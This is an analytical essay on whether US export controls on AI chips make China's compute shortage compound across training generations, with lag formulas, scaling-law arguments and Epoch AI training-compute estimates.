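# Do compute shortages compound? Chip restrictions and the capability gap over successive AI training generations

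## What is the argument that a compute shortage compounds?

An AI developer that cannot buy advanced chips has less computing power for training its models than its rivals. One argument, common in Washington and among American AI companies, is that this disadvantage grows because each new generation of models takes several times more computing power than the last, leaving the developer further behind each time. The main case is China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and if the argument is right, those restrictions should hurt Chinese developers more in later years than they did at first.

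### Compute, chips and scaling laws

Developers make AI models out of data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold. TSMC in Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on chip-printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI work can therefore restrict chips more easily than data or algorithms.

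Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, takes roughly 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP to train. The chips that do this arithmetic are called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series, and developers link tens of thousands of them into a cluster for a single training run. Developers also need compute for the experiments that precede a large run and for running the finished model for users.

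A scaling law is a fitted relation between training compute and a model's prediction error, or loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) draws two lessons from their work: loss falls predictably as models, datasets and compute grow, and each further unit buys a smaller improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a later fit:

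$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Increasing compute tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, lowers the loss only from about 1.84 to about 1.80. Developers pay for the extra compute because small reductions in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Dario Amodei suggests as an illustration that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

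A training generation is a step in which developers train a new flagship model, historically with several times more compute than the last. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or about quadrupled each year.

US export controls are meant to keep China from following that curve. They restrict its imports of advanced AI chips, its purchases of the equipment for making such chips, and its use of leading manufacturers such as TSMC, according to Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025). For years Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in another country's data centre, a practice known as remote access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant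 Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule of 19 November 2026, which now requires suppliers to get a licence for chips that they know will give Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

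### The premises

Few of the people who make the argument write it out in full. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. A model's capability depends on the compute that went into training it.
2. Each generation of frontier models needs several times more compute than the last.
3. The restricted developer's supply of compute grows more slowly than its rival's.
4. Efficiency gains do not close the difference.
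5. Therefore the restricted developer's lag grows with every generation.

Nearly all the growth in the lag depends on the claim about supply. If both sides' compute rose fourfold each generation, the follower would keep the same fraction of the leader's compute, however high the requirements became.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) makes one of the strongest versions of the supply claim. Even if Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which CFR considers very aggressive assumptions, its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power to 4% and then 2%. But this compares only Huawei with Nvidia, and Chinese developers have other sources of chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accounts for both smuggling and domestic manufacturing, and expects China's share of compute to stay at roughly 15% through 2027.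 If that forecast is right, the supply claim is wrong, and the argument fails even if its other claims are true.

If a developer with fewer chips and its richer rival both have better training methods, the ratio of their effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) stays the same. Better methods do make a given result cheaper. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguish two effects of such improvements. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the *performance effect* lets every developer, including the richest, get more from the same budget. Amodei adds that companies spend the savings on smarter models instead of cutting their budgets.

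So efficiency gains cancel out to the extent that developers share them. A follower may narrow the difference by finding methods that the leader lacks, or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pilz and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which the biggest investors develop methods that they keep to themselves, and the difference grows faster than one would expect from chip counts alone.

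### Widening is not yet compounding

Suppose the leader multiplies its training compute by 4 each generation and the follower multiplies its own by 3. If the leader starts with twice as much, the ratio between them goes from 2 to 2.7, then 3.6, then 4.7. It rises by a third each time, like money earning interest, which is probably why writers use the word "compounding". But the increase comes entirely from the unequal growth rates, and nothing that happens in one generation affects the next.

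A compute shortage compounds in the strict sense only if the shortage in one generation makes the next one larger. This could happen in several ways. A weaker model earns less revenue, so its developer can afford fewer chips. With fewer chips, the developer runs fewer experiments and improves its methods more slowly. And where researchers use their own models to help build the next ones, a weaker model helps less. In the example, the follower's multiplier would decline, say from 3 to 2.7 to 2.4, and the ratio would go from 2 to 2.7, then 4.0, then 6.6.

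In symbols, let $R_n$ be the compute ratio in generation $n$, and let $g_L$ and $g_F$ be the factors by which the leader's and the follower's compute grow:

$$R_{n+1} = R_n \cdot \frac{g_L}{g_F}$$

The gap widens whenever $g_L$ is larger than $g_F$. It compounds only if a large $R_n$ pushes $g_F$ down or $g_L$ up. (Feedback through slower research would show up in effective compute before it showed up in chip counts, so the same formula applies there with effective compute in place of raw compute.)

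The difference would show if Washington lifted every restriction tomorrow. If the restrictions had only held down the follower's growth rate, the gap would stop growing. With strong feedback, it could keep growing for some time, because the follower would still have less revenue and slower research. The claim that a compounding lead could outlast the policy that created it is much bigger than the claim that restrictions widen the gap while in force, and it needs separate evidence.

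Writers often don't distinguish a widening gap from a compounding one. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) predicts that the American lead in AI hardware "will become clear and compounding" because new chips keep improving past a fixed legal threshold while Chinese stockpiles age. That mechanism widens the gap, but it doesn't involve one generation's shortage contributing to the next.

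### Three measures of the gap

"The gap" can refer to at least three quantities.

The *compute ratio* is one side's compute divided by the other's. The ratio for two countries' total compute can differ from the ratio for a single training run, since a country with a tenth of its rival's chips can still devote as many as the rival does to one run.

The *capability lag* is the number of months by which the follower reaches a given capability later than the leader.

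A gap in *index points* is the difference between two models' scores on a common scale. The usual scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests.

The gap in capability and the follower's lag in time can move in opposite directions. Suppose that ten times more effective compute adds 10 points on an imaginary index, and that both sides have equally good methods. At the earlier date, the leader's effective compute has been growing fourfold a year and the follower has a quarter as much, so the follower is about 6 points and one year behind. At the later date, the leader's has been growing tenfold a year and the follower has a sixth as much, so the follower is about 8 points but only about nine months behind.

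| Measure | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 4 | 6 |
| Gap in index points | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Capability lag in months | 12 | 9.3 |

The follower has fallen further behind in compute, and the gap in points has grown by almost two. Measured in time, however, the gap has narrowed from twelve months to nine, because the leader is improving faster and needs less time to gain a given number of points.

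Whether a capability gap grows or shrinks can also depend on how it is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One wants a higher success rate on tasks of a fixed length. Success cannot exceed 100%, so she will eventually see little difference between the best models and cheaper ones. The other wants agents that can handle longer and longer tasks, so he keeps benefiting from the largest models. The gap between two AI developers could therefore shrink on the first measure while growing on the second, and the paper gives the US and China as a possible example.

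### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Barath Harithas makes a threshold version of this argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. But he argues that these national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single developer to match the leading American training runs. He thinks it can for runs of around 100,000 GPUs, and possibly for runs several times larger. However, GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs in 2023, and he argues that if a single frontier model takes millions by 2030, a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough. Unlike the numbered argument, this version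 predicts that a follower will keep up for years before falling behind, so a small lag today would be poor evidence against it.

In his version of the argument, in the RAND commentary, Heim distinguishes between the compute needed for one model and for a whole economy. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and thought this was consistent with the controls. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far less can still concentrate enough on one. He compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but not in volume. He adds that the controls "may eventually bite harder" as clusters grow, because matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, along with more energy and harder engineering.

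Heim uses the word "compounds" to describe how an advantage in compute becomes a broader economic advantage. He argues that more chips mean more AI "workers" in drug discovery, logistics and AI research, and so more growth. He outlines a feedback loop but does not trace it back to the next training run, and his main claim would hold even if Chinese and American models remained equally capable.

Amodei makes both claims in one essay, which is partly why readers confuse them. He judges DeepSeek's V3 model to be close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older. He also repeats reports that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he guesses is within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had. In a footnote he expects that difference "to grow greatly on the next generation of clusters, because of export controls", which is a claim only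 that the difference will widen. Later, and more tentatively, he makes the strict claim that if China cannot get millions of chips, there is "at least the possibility" that a temporary American lead becomes durable, because AI systems can eventually help to make better AI systems. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. That is a reason to check his numbers, though it does not make his reasoning wrong.

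Anthropic restated the case in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation of American models. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a growing lag would confirm it and a steady one could be attributed to loopholes that are still open. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, called the paper dogmatic in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* and complained of an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence.

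### The case against it

Opponents accept that there is a shortage but expect engineers to adapt to it. After DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were learning to get more out of limited computing power. DeepSeek had used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, and had made up for much of the handicap in software.

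They also argue that followers need less computing power than the leader. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the computing power needed to push the frontier keeps rising, while the amount needed to reach any given level keeps falling. Amodei himself guesses that the cost of reaching a given level falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the leader's budget can reproduce a given model about a year later. Gundlach and colleagues go further, arguing from the scaling law that diminishing returns will eventually leave even the fastest-growing developers with little advantage.

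Amodei, who defends the controls, calls DeepSeek-V3 an expected point on an existing cost curve and expects American companies to adopt its innovations soon. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also defends them, grants that necessity drove some of DeepSeek's inventions, but replies that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without 90% of their computing resources. That reply answers only the extreme version of the objection, that scarcity leaves a developer better off. Scarcity can hurt a developer overall and still push it towards methods that make up part of the loss.

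Sanders supports the controls and expects China to remain a "fast follower" for as long as the American advantage in compute lasts. A follower can stay a year behind without the gap growing, so much of the dispute is about whether the delay will lengthen, and both camps could accept most of the same facts about 2025. A 2026 Brookings analysis concedes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to artificial general intelligence mattered, but argues that China is pursuing another approach to AI. If so, the lag could grow with every generation without determining which country gains more from the technology.

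## When does a compute gap become a growing capability gap?

A developer whose effective compute grows more slowly than its rival's falls further behind every year. If both growth rates stay constant, its delay behind the rival grows at a steady pace, and simple algebra gives the size of that delay. The calculation assumes that capability rises with effective compute along the same curve for both developers.

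### The lag formula

Suppose a leader and a follower start level, each with effective compute $E_0$. Let $g_L$ and $g_F$ now stand for continuous annual growth rates instead of growth factors per generation. (Fivefold growth in a year is a continuous rate of ln 5, or about 1.61.) After $t$ years the follower has

$$E_F(t) = E_0\,e^{g_F t}$$

The leader had the same amount at some earlier date $s$, when $g_L s = g_F t$. So $s = t\,g_F/g_L$, and the lag is the difference between $t$ and $s$:

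$$\text{lag}(t) = t\left(1 - \frac{g_F}{g_L}\right)$$

If both growth rates are constant, the lag grows linearly. If $g_F$ is 80% of $g_L$, the follower falls another fifth of a year behind each year. If the rates are equal, the lag doesn't grow. A leader that begins with $R_0$ times the follower's effective compute has a head start of $\ln R_0 / g_L$ years, which is added to the lag from the formula. With a fourfold head start and both sides growing fivefold a year, the follower stays about 10 months behind.

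When a shortage compounds, the lag grows faster each year, because the follower's growth rate falls (or the leader's rises) as the gap gets bigger. Suppose the leader grows fivefold a year. A follower growing threefold is 3.8 months behind after one year, 7.6 after two and 11.4 after three. If its growth instead slips from 3x to 2.7x to 2.4x, it is 3.8, 8.4 and 13.9 months behind. The difference after three years is only two and a half months, and flagship models are often released many months apart, so a few years of data may not be enough to tell a compounding lag from one that widens at a steady rate.

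### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, and a generation is a tenfold increase. The leader completes a generation in ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, while the follower needs ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.10 years. Each generation therefore adds about 8 months to the lag, so the follower finishes its third generation about two years after the leader.

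Lag estimates depend on the date they start from, so anyone comparing them should check it. Three years into this example, the follower has the compute that the leader had 11 months earlier, but it will need another 17 months to reach the leader's current level because its compute grows more slowly. Both numbers are correct. An analyst who looks back from the follower's latest model will report a shorter lag than one who waits for the follower to match the leader's latest model.

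If both sides also gain threefold a year in algorithmic efficiency, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the follower's 9-fold. Combining the two kinds of growth goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which plotted them in a single graph of effective compute. After three years the leader's effective compute is 4.6 times the follower's, the same ratio as without the efficiency gains, but the lag is about 7 months instead of about 11.

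To see why, write $c_L$ and $c_F$ for the growth rates of the two sides' raw compute and $a$ for the efficiency growth that they share:

$$\text{lag}(t) = t\,\frac{c_L - c_F}{c_L + a}$$

Shared efficiency gains leave the compute gap unchanged but speed up both sides, so the follower covers the gap in less time. Each generation with a tenfold increase in raw compute now adds about 4 months to the lag instead of 8. The premise that efficiency gains do not close the difference is therefore right about the compute ratio, and the lag does keep growing, but more slowly.

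### Old capabilities and new ones

Pilz and colleagues describe the same arithmetic without the time lag. Better hardware and algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance for less money (the access effect) or get a better model for the same budget (the performance effect).

OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost. By 2023, though, OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4. Smaller developers could now afford a model as capable as GPT-3, but OpenAI had used better methods and a bigger budget to build a more capable one.

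Pilz and colleagues start with three simplifying assumptions: every developer's budget stays constant, all developers benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, and nobody can use a model they did not train. Under these assumptions, the lag formula gives a constant lag. If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower and efficiency improves threefold a year, the follower reaches every level 2.1 years late. The two effects alone therefore don't make anyone fall further behind. In their account, the gap grows once budgets can change, because the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than everyone else.

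A ceiling on useful performance instead narrows the gap. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader in that task has almost nothing left to gain, while followers can match it at ever lower cost. But Pilz and colleagues add that a small lead can still matter a lot in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. In algorithmic trading, for example, a tiny advantage in speed can bring in most of the profit.

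### Do both sides get the same efficiency gains?

The seven-month figure depends on both developers gaining threefold a year from better methods. I expect sceptics to question this assumption first, and there are reasons to think it could be wrong in either direction.

Efficiency gains may depend on a developer's own compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which need compute. In this model, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. The paper applies the model only to OpenAI, but it extends easily to two rivals that learn nothing from each other. If the leader's fivefold growth in compute brings threefold efficiency gains, the follower's threefold growth brings only 2.1-fold gains. Effective compute then grows 15-fold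 for the leader and 6.4-fold for the follower, and the lag after three years is back to about 11 months. Efficiency now multiplies both growth rates by the same number instead of adding the same amount to each, so it cancels out of $g_F/g_L$.

Some methods may also work only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that developers scaling along the compute frontier have had efficiency gains of tens of thousands-fold, while smaller developers have seen progress closer to that of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them. A developer whose compute stopped growing would eventually stop improving, however good the new algorithms were. In the worked example, a follower that gained nothing from better methods would be 21 months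 behind after three years.

But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to look for methods that suit small scale. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, raises the possibility that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier, which would also favour followers. The access effect would then be stronger than the performance effect, and a single figure for effective compute would overstate the follower's lag.

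### What happens if the follower learns from the leader

The formula treats the two developers as runners in separate lanes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets the follower copy. His follower advances at speed $a$ through its own research and also closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the remaining capability gap each month, through what he calls diffusion. If the leader advances at a constant speed $\nu$, the gap moves towards

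$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

The wider the gap, the more the follower can copy. Eventually copying makes up for its slower research, and the two advance at the same speed. Dividing this constant gap by the leader's speed gives a lag of $(1 - a/\nu)/\delta$ months, which is the earlier formula with $1/\delta$ in place of elapsed time. Slower research alone therefore doesn't make the lag grow forever.

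How much this matters depends on $\delta$, which nobody has measured directly. Gan gets 10.6% a month by fitting his model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. At that rate, if capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a follower whose compute grows threefold while the leader's grows fivefold would never be more than about 3 months behind. At 2% a month, the limit would be about 16 months, and the lag would take years to approach it. After two years the follower would be about 6 months behind, compared with 7.6 months with no copying at all, so a lag that will level off can be hard to tell from one that will keep growing.

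Copying also makes a short lag a poor guide to what the follower could do alone. Gan distinguishes the lag from the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop entirely and still remain ahead. In his scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress, but as the gap closes there is less to copy, until only the follower's own slow research remains. The lag and the catch-up time are assumptions based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, and only the 81% is a result of Gan's model. But the distinction between lag and catch-up time holds for any follower that relies heavily on the leader.

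### The gap depends on the scale

A lag in months doesn't depend on the capability scale used, provided that the scale rises with effective compute. Replacing prediction error with exam scores relabels each level but doesn't change when each developer reaches it. The size of the gap between two models on a given day does depend on the scale.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a loss law in which loss falls towards a floor of 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss remaining above the floor. That remainder shrinks as compute grows, so the same ratio of compute produces a smaller difference in loss.

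In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, the method behind the ECI. On this scale, by contrast, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within a family of models trained in the same way. Their average slope implies that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points, whether from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP or from 10^26 to 10^27. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

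They also fitted their scores to time horizons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Combining this fit with the one between compute and scores implies that ten times more compute lengthens the horizon about fourfold.

The table compares a leader with a follower that uses the same methods but always has a tenth as much compute. The follower's assumed starting time horizon is one hour.

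| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Gap in loss | Gap in capability score | Gap in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.061 | 0.39 | 3 hours |
| 10^26 | 0.043 | 0.39 | 12 hours |
| 10^27 | 0.030 | 0.39 | 48 hours |

The compute ratio is the same in every row, but the gap shrinks, stays the same or grows depending on the column. If both sides' effective compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's lag is also the same in every row, at 17 months.

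The evidence for the straight line is fairly thin. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The newest gave a much lower figure than the other two, and they could not explain why. Whitfill and colleagues tested time horizons on two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that each percentage increase in compute brought a roughly constant percentage gain in horizon, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, though less so after correcting for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had divided compute between model size and data. Many of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. This evidence gives reasonable support for the shape of the curve, but not for projecting it several generations ahead.

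### Do "meek" models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues use the loss law to argue that small developers will eventually come close to the largest. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. Each year, better hardware gives it 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms multiply its effective compute by 2.8. The leading developer starts at the same level and gets both improvements, but also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year.

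At first the leader pulls away. Later, the leader's loss is so close to the floor that more compute hardly reduces it, while the meek model still has room to improve. The difference in loss peaks and then declines towards zero. Setting its derivative to zero gives the date of the peak:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\ln(1+r)}{\alpha \ln g_i}, \qquad r = \frac{\ln g_i}{\ln g_h + \ln g_a}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the exponent of the loss law, 0.155, and $g_h$, $g_a$ and $g_i$ are the annual growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. The ratio $r$ compares the growth that only the leader has with the growth that both share. With these values, the peak comes a little over three years after the start. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, the peak comes after about ten years.

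This can happen even if the follower's budget is not constant. In the worked example with shared efficiency gains, the difference in loss peaks after about 2.6 years. By the sixth year it is a third below its peak, even though the leader has 21 times as much effective compute as the follower and the lag is more than a year.

Gundlach and colleagues gauge a difference in loss by how much text an ideal observer would have to read to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The amount is inversely proportional to the difference in loss. For the gaps in the table, it is about 43, 62 and 88 tokens (words or word fragments), so the models become harder to tell apart. A real reader would need far more text, but 88 tokens is only a short paragraph, so a difference of 0.03 in loss is not obviously negligible.

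Their own data are mixed. When they compared the best model overall with the best one available at a fixed usage price, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, converged quickly. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the evidence inconclusive. The price comparison also reflects who can afford to run a good model more than who can train one, and chip restrictions mainly concern training.

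The paper limits its claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. The loss law may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Two models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. Only a few tokens in a body of text depend on arithmetic, for example, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. Since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, I think these exceptions cover much of what people want to know about frontier models.

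### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the meek-models paper, returned to the question in July 2026 and argued that the answer depends on how the gap is measured. They call a measure "meek" if the gap on it eventually vanishes for any two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, and "mighty" otherwise.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. This covers loss and every test with a maximum score of 100%. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows smoothly enough and more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Log log C grows extremely slowly, because a developer has to square its compute each time to raise it by the same amount. A score that rises linearly with log C grows much faster, so it is mighty. On the scale of Ho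 and colleagues, the gap in the worked example would widen by about 0.09 points a year and reach 0.86 after ten years, roughly the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

The same models can converge on one measure and diverge on a closely related one. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that the follower's model always makes twice as many mistakes as the leader's. When the error rates are 2% and 1% per step, the follower has an even chance of completing a task of 34 steps, and the leader one of 69. When the rates have fallen to 0.2% and 0.1%, the figures are 346 and 693. The difference in error rates has shrunk from a full percentage point to a tenth of one, while the difference in task length has grown tenfold. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. An agent that checks its own work would depart from this pattern.)

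The right measure therefore depends on what someone wants from the model. Chess programs may keep getting stronger for as long as their developers add compute, but one running on a cheap smartphone can already beat the human world champion. The gap between engines stopped mattering long ago to people who want to beat human players, though it still matters to those who want to beat other engines.

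Even on a measure where the gap eventually closes, closing it can take a long time. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer that both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. They assume that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025. With their constants, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026. On four-hour tasks it peaks at about 47 points, more than a year later. Because the peak is later and larger for harder tasks, the gap on whatever tasks are currently difficult could look wide for many years, even though the gap on each individual test eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

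A developer can also fall further behind in time while its scores converge with the leader's. In the same calculation, the fixed-budget developer follows the same path as the frontier developer at 55% of the speed. It loses about 5.4 months every year and is four and a half years behind after a decade, even on measures where the gap in scores has almost vanished.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that where performance has a limit, export controls delay a rival but do not keep it permanently behind, provided that its effective compute still grows exponentially. Where unbounded performance matters, controls can sustain a lasting gap. The fixed-budget developer in their model differs from a Chinese one in two ways. Chinese companies can raise their spending, so assuming a constant budget is too harsh. The modeled developer also benefits from every improvement in hardware, whereas the controls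 are meant to deny China those improvements. If it gained only from better algorithms, it would fall about 6.9 months further behind each year instead of 5.4.

For some capabilities, such as reliably finding serious software vulnerabilities, the follower's lag in reaching a threshold matters more than the gap in scores. In the worked example with shared efficiency gains, the follower crosses a threshold about 3 months after the leader if the leader took one year to reach it, and 14 months after if the leader took five years.

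## Do frontier models still need more compute each generation?

The leading American AI developers still multiply their total compute every year. It is less clear whether each new flagship model also takes a bigger training run. The largest known runs grew four- to fivefold a year until mid-2025, but several of the best models of that period came from much smaller runs. There are no reliable public figures for 2026 models.

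### The fivefold trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over that period, the compute used to train the five largest models of the day rose about 10,000-fold. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 4x to 6x a year, which compounds over three years to between 64 and 216 times as much compute.

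Epoch AI calculates this growth rate by estimating the compute of each model for which it has enough information, then fitting an exponential curve to the models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. In its most detailed account of the method, which uses data up to May 2024, the result depends on which years and models are included. Compute for frontier models of all kinds grew 5.3x a year from 2010, but growth slowed to about 4.2x a year around 2018. The later rate falls to 3.3x if the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. For the ten largest language models, compute grew 5.0x a year after mid-2020, with an interval from 3.1x to 7.3x. Changing the number of models that count as "frontier" made little difference.

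Epoch AI also checked the growth rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Fourfold annual growth would put the largest model of March 2023 at 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and fivefold growth at 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10^25. This is a fairly weak test, because GPT-4 was already in the data used to calculate the growth rates. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI could have narrowed the rate only to between 3x and 7x a year.

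### Estimates for individual models

Epoch AI labels each estimate with its level of confidence. The table lists the estimates for some American models alongside their Epoch Capabilities Index scores, as Epoch AI calculated them in late 2025.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Speculative | 130.0 |
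| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |

Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is growth of 3.9x a year, a little below the trend. GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, or 1.6x a year, and still scored higher than Grok 4. Both 2025 estimates are speculative, but if the Grok 4 estimate is right, the GPT-5 estimate would have to be more than seven times too low for the two runs to be the same size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 came out in the same month, and Claude scored slightly higher with less than a tenth of the compute, though the error ranges of their scores overlap.

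The trend line follows the models with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its rivals.

Capability growth did not slow during this period. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year. For OpenAI's flagships, the premise that each generation needs more compute therefore held only weakly in this period. OpenAI had used about a hundred times more compute for each earlier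 whole-number GPT generation, but only about three times more for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.

There are fewer public estimates after that. Epoch AI's late-2025 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. There appears to be no estimate with a published method for any closed model of 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the ECI in November according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the biggest would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but no public figure confirms or rules out a run of that size.

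### Why GPT-5 took a smaller run

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its reasoning and its performance on particular tasks, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

OpenAI had tried the older approach with GPT-4.5, the model before GPT-5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so OpenAI had to train it across several while "aiming for another 10x jump". In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. If GPT-5 had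 followed the older approach, its pre-training alone would have taken about 10^27 FLOP.

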